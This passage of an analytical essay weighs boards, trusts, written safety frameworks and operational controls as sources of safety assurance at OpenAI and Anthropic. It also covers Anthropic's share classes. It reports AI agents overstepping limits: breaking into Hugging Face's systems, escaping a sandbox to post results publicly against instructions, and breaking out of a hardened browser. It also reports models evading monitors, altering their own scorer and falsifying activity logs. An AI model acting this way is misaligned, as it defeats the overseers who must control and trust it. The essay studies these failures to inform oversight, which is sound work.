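# Governance structures, written commitments and operational controls as sources of safety assurance at frontier AI developers

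## What safety assurance is and where a developer can get it

Safety assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that other people can check, that a system or a company will not cause a stated harm. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long required operators to show why an aircraft or reactor is safe before running it. In artificial intelligence, this demand falls mainly on frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for the ability to help build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so outsiders have reason to ask why they should believe the models won't cause a disaster.

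The words "stated harm" matter because a company can offer good assurance about one harm and none about another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

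People who discuss the safety of AI companies often confuse a promise, a power to act, and evidence that a measure works. A promise states what the company will do, for instance that it will stop developing a model at some level of ability until it has adequate safeguards. A power to act is someone's recognised ability to make that happen, such as a board's ability to overrule the chief executive or an engineer's ability to shut down a training run. Evidence that a measure works might be a test that counts how often a safeguard fails across several thousand attacks. A company can keep its promise to install a filter that then fails to block some of what it should, and a board with full power to stop a release can still never receive the information that would lead it to do so.

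Developers draw assurance from three sources. One is a stewardship body, which is a trust, foundation or board committee that holds power over a company to protect a mission rather than profit. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors through a special share without economic rights, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

Written commitments are another source of assurance. The main example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a decision to stop. Eight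 gave conditions for halting a release and seven for halting development. The only element METR found in all twelve was a provision for updating the policy.

The remaining source is operational controls, which are measures that act on a system while people train, test or use it. One example is a program that monitors a model and alerts staff when it tries to access a computer without permission.

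### What a board does and whom it answers to

Stockholders elect a corporation's board of directors. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which broadly require them to make informed, careful decisions and to put the interests of the company and its stockholders before their own.

In the 2023 post that introduced its trust, Anthropic explained why this arrangement pushes directors towards profit. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Lawyers have argued at length over whether directors may put customers or the public ahead of stockholders, but Anthropic set that question aside because the main mechanisms of accountability all favour stockholders whatever the answer.

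A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

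This legal form mostly gives directors latitude. They have a legal answer for a stockholder who complains that they delayed a profitable model on safety grounds, but if they release it anyway, they can usually reply that they weighed the public benefit and decided in favor of release. The form gives the public no vote on directors, and Anthropic itself judged it insufficient because it doesn't make directors accountable to anyone new. The company created the trust to try to fill that gap.

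A board normally appoints executives to run operations. Most directors work part-time, meet at intervals and rely on the executives for much of what they know, so they approve the largest decisions and leave the rest to management. A stewardship body that acts by electing directors is even further from operations. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect its trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Bodies this far from operations can decide whether to release a model next quarter, but they are much less able to respond to an alarm in the middle of the night.

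### One model from training to release

OpenAI's published accounts of several steps leading to the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 show how the three sources combine in practice. The same formal decision process applies to all of these steps. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept, and can decide without the panel. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the panel's members and chair. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and the release of new models, can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

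That is the formal arrangement, but OpenAI attributed the decisions to "we" in its posts about Astra of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the panel, the chief executive or the board made any particular decision.

**Training.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The tasks often involve writing and running code, so the model can affect other computers before it is deployed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies only partly at this stage. During development, a model at the "High" capability level needs security controls, and a model at the "Critical" level needs full safeguards even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

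The controls on training include sandboxes (closed environments for running code), limits on network access, and monitoring. Their protection depends on coverage, the share of a system's activity on which each control runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. It then made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring requires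 computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

**Internal testing.** Staff run automated tests and set in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then judges from the results and other evidence whether it has. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an assessment in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands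 on the underlying computer.

Testing of this kind is itself hazardous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

**Internal use** means running a model inside the company, for testing, training or research, before or without public release. Staff may use a model for months before the public hears of it. The Preparedness Framework covers agents in internal use if they represent a substantial advance in capability, and it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework extends to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model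 gets around oversight. For Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encrypted copies of the model, alignment tests that could block internal use, an initial period of restricted access, and monitoring of all work with tools.

An incident with an earlier OpenAI model shows why this stage deserves attention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and released for limited internal use. In one exercise, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit results to a public GitHub page. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then followed the benchmark's instructions.

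OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and built on it. The consequences were mild, and conflicting instructions partly explain the behaviour. Still, information permanently left the company without anyone having decided to release it. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured the failures it saw in this period. It paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. A framework that applied only at release would not have covered this episode.

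**Public release.** Before a model is released, the Safety Advisory Group weighs a report on its capabilities against a report on its safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code of practice. The controls on the public version of Astra include training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that look for misuse, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI also uses tools to monitor all of the public model's work for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

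Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt training, testing or release. At OpenAI, the chief executive can refuse a release and the board can overrule the chief executive. Teams below that level can stop work more quickly. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is attractive because it favours stopping when the teams are in doubt. But OpenAI described it in a company post as its "current implementation" and did not explain who may restart the work or what happens if an executive disagrees with the pause.

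### Why the evidence is hard to compare

Operational controls produce measurable results. On OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Anyone with access can repeat such a test thousands of times, and a reader can use the failure rate to estimate an attacker's chance of success. If 0.21% of attacks succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

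The numbers hold for the test conditions but may not hold for the conditions real attackers choose. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The Preparedness Framework uses such results to support an argument. One of its claims is that a model cannot cause harm because it lacks the necessary access. The safeguard for this claim is to limit the model's internet connections and credentials, and the check is to try to break those limits. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its value to outsiders depends on how much of the evidence they can inspect.

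Anyone who obtains the charter or trust agreement can read what legal powers a body has, often with more precision than any test of a model allows. It is harder to learn how the body uses those powers, because occasions to use them are rare and boards meet in private. If a board has never reversed a release decision, the record looks the same whether every release deserved to go ahead or the directors were unwilling to stop a bad one. Legal powers therefore have no failure rate that can be compared with the 0.21%.

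With written commitments, the evidence is the text, its revisions, and the company's conduct once the conditions are met, which may take a long time. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and the Preparedness Framework called for a halt to further development until it had. The clause did not apply to any model until Astra, sixteen months later. OpenAI then paused some training and some internal work, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and released the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. Whether this was the halt that the framework called for depends on when OpenAI had "specified" those safeguards, and the framework gives nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation the authority to decide that.

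## The arguments for relying on structures, commitments or controls

Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation could rule on whether the company had kept its promise about Astra. People who find that unsatisfactory propose different remedies. Some would change who holds power over the company, and some would write a tighter commitment. Others would focus on monitoring and isolating the models, or would hand the decision to a government. Almost no one holds only one of these views, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for at least three of them. They disagree mainly about which source of assurance the others depend on.

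### Structure first

A company can change its own safety policy, and every policy in METR's comparison provided for this. People who put governance structure first conclude that a policy's wording matters less than who can change it and what those people stand to gain. They add that a board can respond to dangers that a written threshold does not cover because its drafters did not foresee them.

Anthropic's outside lawyers made a version of this case when they described its trust for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and acknowledged that outside laws and norms did not yet limit AI companies as they limit other makers of powerful technology. So the company tried to build a limit into its own ownership. The trustees gain the power to elect more directors over time, up to a majority, and choose their own successors.

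OpenAI's version is the Safety and Security Committee. The four-member panel, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the authority to halt the company's releases (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, was asked in a November 2026 interview whether Altman is trustworthy. According to the summary in Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she replied that we are in poor shape if our hopes for the future depend on any single person being trustworthy. She therefore wants different structures, and more people with more perspectives taking part.

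Her own experience also illustrates the main objection to relying on structure, which is that a legal power is weaker than it appears if staff and investors can make it too damaging to use. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but he returned as chief executive and she resigned.

The other objection is that a structure is itself a set of rules that somebody can rewrite. At Anthropic, investors hold that power in the last resort, because a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The company's lawyers presented this as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time.

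### Commitments first

Companies that adopt thresholds make a hard decision before they know what they will have to give up. Under the usual "if-then" commitment, if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company adds a stated safeguard or stops.

The argument for deciding early is that by the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has paid for the training run, its customers are waiting and its rivals are close behind. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who has the power to stop an AI developer, cites The Information's estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Agreements of that size give executives a strong motive to read a borderline test result as a pass.

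Other fields have dealt with similar pressure by setting rules in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a set amount, a rule they wrote "when everyone was calm", as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it. Before a trial, medical researchers register what will count as success, because otherwise the definition tends to shift to fit the result.

A published threshold also gives outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to. It is much easier to show that an executive broke a promise to stop at a particular score than to disprove a claim that "we judged it safe enough."

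Amodei has argued that good practices spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few did, he writes, other companies nearly always took more interest in those practices. Written thresholds suit this process because rivals can copy them more easily than they can copy another company's good judgement.

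However, Amodei also asks readers to rely on judgement. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. If-then commitments are supposed to replace promises of this kind, because nobody else can check whether the condition for stopping has been met.

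The main objection to the commitments-first position is that thresholds still require judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour thresholds, concede that rules "relocate" discretion into defining the trigger, measuring it and verifying that a model has reached it. A company under pressure can choose an easier test or dispute the result. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a separate policy.

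A company that honours its threshold while its rivals ignore theirs also falls behind them, possibly with no gain in safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that binding stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up, as many treaties do. Without such an agreement, a company can repeal its promise when keeping it becomes a burden, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The if-then argument rests on the correct premise that people decide better in advance, but an advance decision only helps if someone other than the promiser can enforce it.

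### Controls first

The core argument for putting controls first is that a filter or a closed port can stop a program from sending data out of a network, while a charter can't. Speed strengthens this argument, because an agent can break into a computer in less time than it takes to call a board meeting.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the best-known holder of this view in the autumn of 2026. At the All-In Summit in September, he said the first requirement was that the companies building AI be in control of it and have good tests, according to The Tribune's *If you want safe AI make sure labs are in control*. He did not object to outside evaluators, whom he compared to financial auditors, but he saw no need for new laws. According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, Huang thinks market forces already give companies enough reason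 to hold back an unsafe product, and that a company should pause if it feels it is losing control of its development, fix the problem and then continue. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, covered an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which Huang repeated his advice not to ship unsafe products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a related commercial argument, that any developer that neglects alignment will fall behind.

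Nvidia sells chips to these developers and would lose sales if they slowed down, so Huang was not neutral. But the causal argument doesn't depend on him. Amodei makes much of the same argument when he writes that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and tests, and that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully people train a model and how well they can look inside it. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory. Under this theory, a company with good enough engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems but doubts that they will be enough for much more capable ones.

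Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. A company can strengthen its sandboxes, she argued, but its agents will be much more capable six months later, and if they have the same motives they will search for the remaining holes. She wants models that have no motive to cheat on tests, and uniformly enforced rules.

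If controls and capabilities are in a race, somebody has to decide how fast capabilities may grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. Whoever controls the training budget has to make that decision, since a filter cannot.

The advice not to ship an unsafe product also fails to address harms that occur before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's cyberattacks happened during research and testing, before any customer was involved. Huang asked for safe testing as well as safe products, but he left each company to judge whether its own testing was safe, and in the July attack a company judged wrongly.

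### Outside enforcement first

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the other positions all leave the decision with the wrong people. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), he lists what OpenAI decided for itself before the July attack. It chose to build a model with these capabilities, chose the test's conditions and objectives, and chose to leave off the safeguards meant to contain the model. He calls the result a foreseeable failure of private decision-making.

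Branch accepts that voluntary cooperation between companies has value, particularly for sharing expertise, but he objects that it can't establish how much risk the public should bear or who has the right to decide. He wants compulsory tests before release for models capable of autonomous cyber operations, standard incident reports, independent assessment of safety claims, and a government with clear authority to intervene.

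Others have proposed institutions to do this work. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for a new expert agency because the American government keeps stretching laws written for other industries and purposes. They compare the result to software patched so often that engineers can no longer add to it safely.

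Toner's view is milder than Branch's. Her call for different structures and more people could lead to a regulator or a better board, and she did not claim in the interview that every private arrangement must fail.

Amodei comes closer to that claim. In June 2026, he proposed modelling AI regulation on bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. In November, he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His five principles for legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, include government authority to block models deemed unsafe, safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help develop its successors.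 Chief executives rarely ask for a power that a regulator could use against their own company, and the request is some evidence that Amodei doubts his company's internal arrangements would be sufficient by themselves.

Critics usually reply that regulation slows useful technology and ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei answered, according to the same report, that it depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies.

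Critics with no stake in the companies share part of the worry. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. She co-wrote a paper warning of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. She also thinks outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

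Legal authority has the same weakness as a board's authority, since the people who hold it may not use it. Aviation is Amodei's chosen model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. In banking, the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

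A further practical difficulty is that most of the law in question does not exist. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November that American legislation had largely stalled. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House might respond coldly to any bill they passed. Democrats also disagree among themselves about how far to go. Representative Greg Casar dismissed Amodei's plan as insufficient and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Until such a law passes, the public has mostly private arrangements to rely on.

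### Does the distinction between technical and institutional control settle the matter?

Rosenbacke and colleagues' distinction between technical and institutional control helps sort these arguments. *Technical control* means that people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. *Institutional control* means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. For example, a working shutdown switch provides technical control, while an engineer who knows when to press it, is allowed to and won't lose her job for doing so provides institutional control.

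They want every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will happen once AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review the results?

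An answer must name the person responsible for the decision, since a committee or a job title can't be questioned afterwards in the same way. It must also give the date the arrangement takes effect and a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must describe a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or state that neither has happened.

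This standard is demanding. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alarms is more specific than most safety promises, but to meet the standard, OpenAI would also have to name the person responsible for the decision, publish how many alarms had led to a pause, and have an independent observer watch a test.

The distinction mostly restates the dispute over which source of assurance comes first. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that technical control gives little protection without people able to use it, and also that nobody can shut down a system built to resist shutdown. Their paper assumes containment, monitoring and reliable shutdown, and calls them its "other half". If each kind of control needs the other, their argument doesn't show which should come first. They also cite and agree with Huang's remarks on auditors, although he wanted no new laws and they think durable oversight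 will need legislation.

The four requirements are more useful than the distinction. They make a vague claim, such as "our board can halt a release", specific enough for an outsider to notice if the mechanism is missing. They also address the weak points of each position, because a threshold without a named decider fails the test, as does a regulator that has never used its powers. The support for the proposal is thinner and comes mainly from fifty older mechanisms, such as juries and product recalls, which the authors describe as "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

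The distinction also has no obvious place for coverage, the share of activity on which a monitor runs. Coverage looks technical because engineers can measure it, but managers choose it and pay for it. A small calculation shows how much can depend on their choice.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a company's models attempt N harmful actions in a year. Controls run on a share *c* of the activity and block a share *b* of the harmful actions they meet. When an action gets through, people may still prevent the harm, but only if four things happen. Someone must detect the failure (probability *d*), the report must reach a person with authority (*e*), that person must decide to stop (*s*), and the stop must come in time (*t*). The expected number of harmful events is then

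Harm = N × [(1 − c) + c(1 − b)] × (1 − d·e·s·t)

If N is 10,000 and a filter checks 95% of actions and blocks 99% of the actions it checks, 500 actions go unchecked and the filter misses another 95, for a total of 595. If *d* is 0.5, *e* is 0.8, *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.5, their product gives people a 10% chance of preventing each harm, so about 536 harmful events remain.

| Change from the starting case | Harmful events remaining |
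|---|---|
| None | 536 |
| Someone with authority always decides to stop (s = 1) | 476 |
| The filter blocks 99.9% (b = 0.999) | 459 |
| Controls run on all activity (c = 1) | 90 |

Replacing the old filter with one that misses a tenth as much removes only 77 of the 536 harmful events. Even a perfect filter would leave 450, because most of the harm happens where no filter is running. Extending the old filter to full coverage would remove 446.

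How well controls work depends on governance, because people decide what the controls cover. OpenAI made its monitoring compulsory across training and testing only after the July attack, and the wider monitoring takes a lot of computing power. An engineer can build the monitor, but someone with authority over the budget has to agree to run it everywhere. This counts against the view that controls can work without boards and policies.

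The example also counts against a pure structure-first view. A decision-maker who always chooses to stop removes only 60 events, because half the failures still go undetected and half the stops still come too late.

Which improvement helps more depends on the company's current coverage. If coverage were already 99.9%, about 99 events would remain. Full coverage would reduce them only to 90, whereas the better filter would reduce them to 18. A company therefore has to know its coverage to tell which improvement matters most, and outsiders need the same figure to judge its claims.

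### Where the example fails

The formula treats every harmful action separately, as if people stopped one and then let the work continue. In practice, a halt usually ends the whole run. If all 595 failures came from a single run, and each had the same 10% chance of triggering a halt, the run would end after about nine harmful events on average. Stop authority can therefore be worth far more than the table suggests. But this only holds if someone is watching, and the chance of detecting a failure is probably much lower where no monitor is running.

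More seriously, the formula treats its terms as independent. Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when one event disables several safeguards at once, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. At an AI developer, the same managers may decide how much activity to monitor, how many people investigate alarms, and whether to interrupt a profitable project. When they are in a hurry, all three decisions can suffer at once.

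Suppose the company has one careful year and one rushed year. In the careful year, coverage is 99% and people prevent 20% of the harms that get past the filter. In the rushed year, coverage is 91% and they prevent none. Averaged over the two years, coverage is still 95% and the chance of prevention is still 10%. The careful year produces about 159 harmful events and the rushed year about 991. The average, 575, is only slightly above the 536 predicted by the simple formula, but the rushed year's total is nearly twice that prediction, and the bad year matters more than the average for harms that a society can't easily recover from.

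The choices Branch lists for OpenAI before the July attack are a common cause of this kind, because the same company selected the model, the test conditions and the objective, and also switched off safeguards. The models can be a common cause too. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agents in July altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A model that can do both can get past a filter and hide the evidence, which lowers *b* and *d* together.

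This is the best argument for giving someone else control of at least one safeguard. NASA has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts, and gives that team its own managers and budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar independence for a supervisor inside each AI developer. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, and the person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive. They admit that the supervisor would still depend on the developer for access and expertise, and that many qualified candidates would have worked for a developer or would hope to.

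## What charters and share structures allow trusts and boards to do

People who don't report to the chief executive already hold some power over Anthropic and OpenAI, and how much they hold depends on legal documents. A company can describe its structure loosely in a blog post, but investors can sue over material errors in the registration statement it must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore deserves more weight than the company's earlier descriptions of its trust.

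### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Companies can divide their stock into classes that carry different votes and different financial rights. Anthropic has five.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
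| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |

The Class F share is unusual because it carries a fixed proportion of the vote. At many technology companies, founders hold shares with ten votes each, so their control shrinks as they sell. Anthropic can issue any amount of new Class A stock without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Each co-founder owns a stake worth more than $20 billion in a company worth more than $1 trillion (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*), so the founders' combined share of the vote is several times their share of the equity.

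Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct it, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes, so Dario Amodei needs three of his co-founders to carry a general vote. One co-founder is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

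This arrangement gives Anthropic strong protection against outside investors. In an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had distrusted him, because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests against the price, and a bidder for Anthropic would also need the founders' votes.

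Strategic partners have even less formal power, since they mostly hold stock without votes. In 2024, when most of Anthropic's new money came from Amazon and Google, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* asked whether the company's structure could withstand pressure from investors of that size. The share structure partly answers that worry, since investors can't use Class N shares to vote out a director, but a partner that supplies computing power has other ways to apply pressure.

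Anthropic's board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting.

### The trust and the seventh director

The trust's five trustees vote its single Class T share as a unit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Amodei, themselves. Removing him would require the votes of a majority of the seven directors. According to Popular AI, the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

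Press accounts differ on whether the trustees control a majority of the board. NPR reported that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. The Associated Press reported that the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. According to the AP, the trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the AP expected the founders to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

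These accounts are compatible. On the cover of the filing, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board, four of seven seats by NPR's count. The word "generally" allows for the exception that the Associated Press described, which leaves the trust able to fill only three seats without anyone else's agreement, one short of a majority.

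Suppose the trustees conclude that a model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees. If the trust's three directors vote to stop the release and the three directors elected by shareholders vote to allow it, the seventh director decides. The trustees can replace any of their own three who refuses to support them, but they need the committee's consent to replace the seventh. The founders can't put an ally in that seat on their own, because the trust nominates the director who fills it.

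The two sides still aren't equal, because management runs the company from day to day and a release it wants will go ahead unless the board acts. An evenly split board doesn't pass a motion to stop. An empty seventh seat could favour the founders further, because the pre-listing certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If the listed company kept that rule, Amodei would decide a three-three split whenever he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest.

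The listing may also have reduced the trust's power. In early October, loops described four seats that the trust elected and did not mention any need for a committee's consent. The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because the trust was also party to an unpublished voting agreement that could already have limited its choices.

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose or recommend a listed company's board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. According to The Standard, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust's formal majority therefore allows Amodei, a co-founder, to help decide who fills the seat on which that majority depends.

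Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, both hold seats that the trust fills. Delaware law lets a board delegate much of its authority to a committee, so this committee could stop a release, but only if the board has given it that power.

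A Delaware director can inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to the job, but a trustee who isn't a director has no such general right. The trustees do receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to ask their directors to object.

### Who can end or amend the trust

Now that Anthropic is listed, all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must approve dissolving the trust, according to NPR. Even a supermajority of stockholders therefore can't dissolve it if one co-founder refuses.

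The shareholder vote is a serious obstacle only if the founders can't win it alone. If the Class F share counts in the vote, seven founders who agree already have 50.1% of the votes. If it doesn't, they must persuade other voters, and employees are obvious candidates. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. NPR put the employees' combined equity at an estimated $232 billion, so they would lose a lot if a delay lowered the share price.

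A smaller amendment, such as one changing how trustees are chosen, could do nearly as much damage as abolishing the trust, because it could let someone take control of it. The trust agreement sets the rule that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When loops wrote about the structure on 7 October, neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement was public, so outsiders couldn't tell who could make such a change or how many votes it took.

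The certificate of incorporation is easier to examine because Delaware supplies copies. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by loops on the forum LessWrong, drew on versions obtained from the state. The version loops examined protected the trust's share well, because converting it into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. That version contained no clause that let shareholders override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

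Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's stated purpose has changed. Its 2021 certificate committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions are so broad that the change probably made little practical difference. The public benefit provisions would still bind the directors if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, but they are a limited safeguard because they are broad enough to allow very different decisions.

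### Is the trust powerless?

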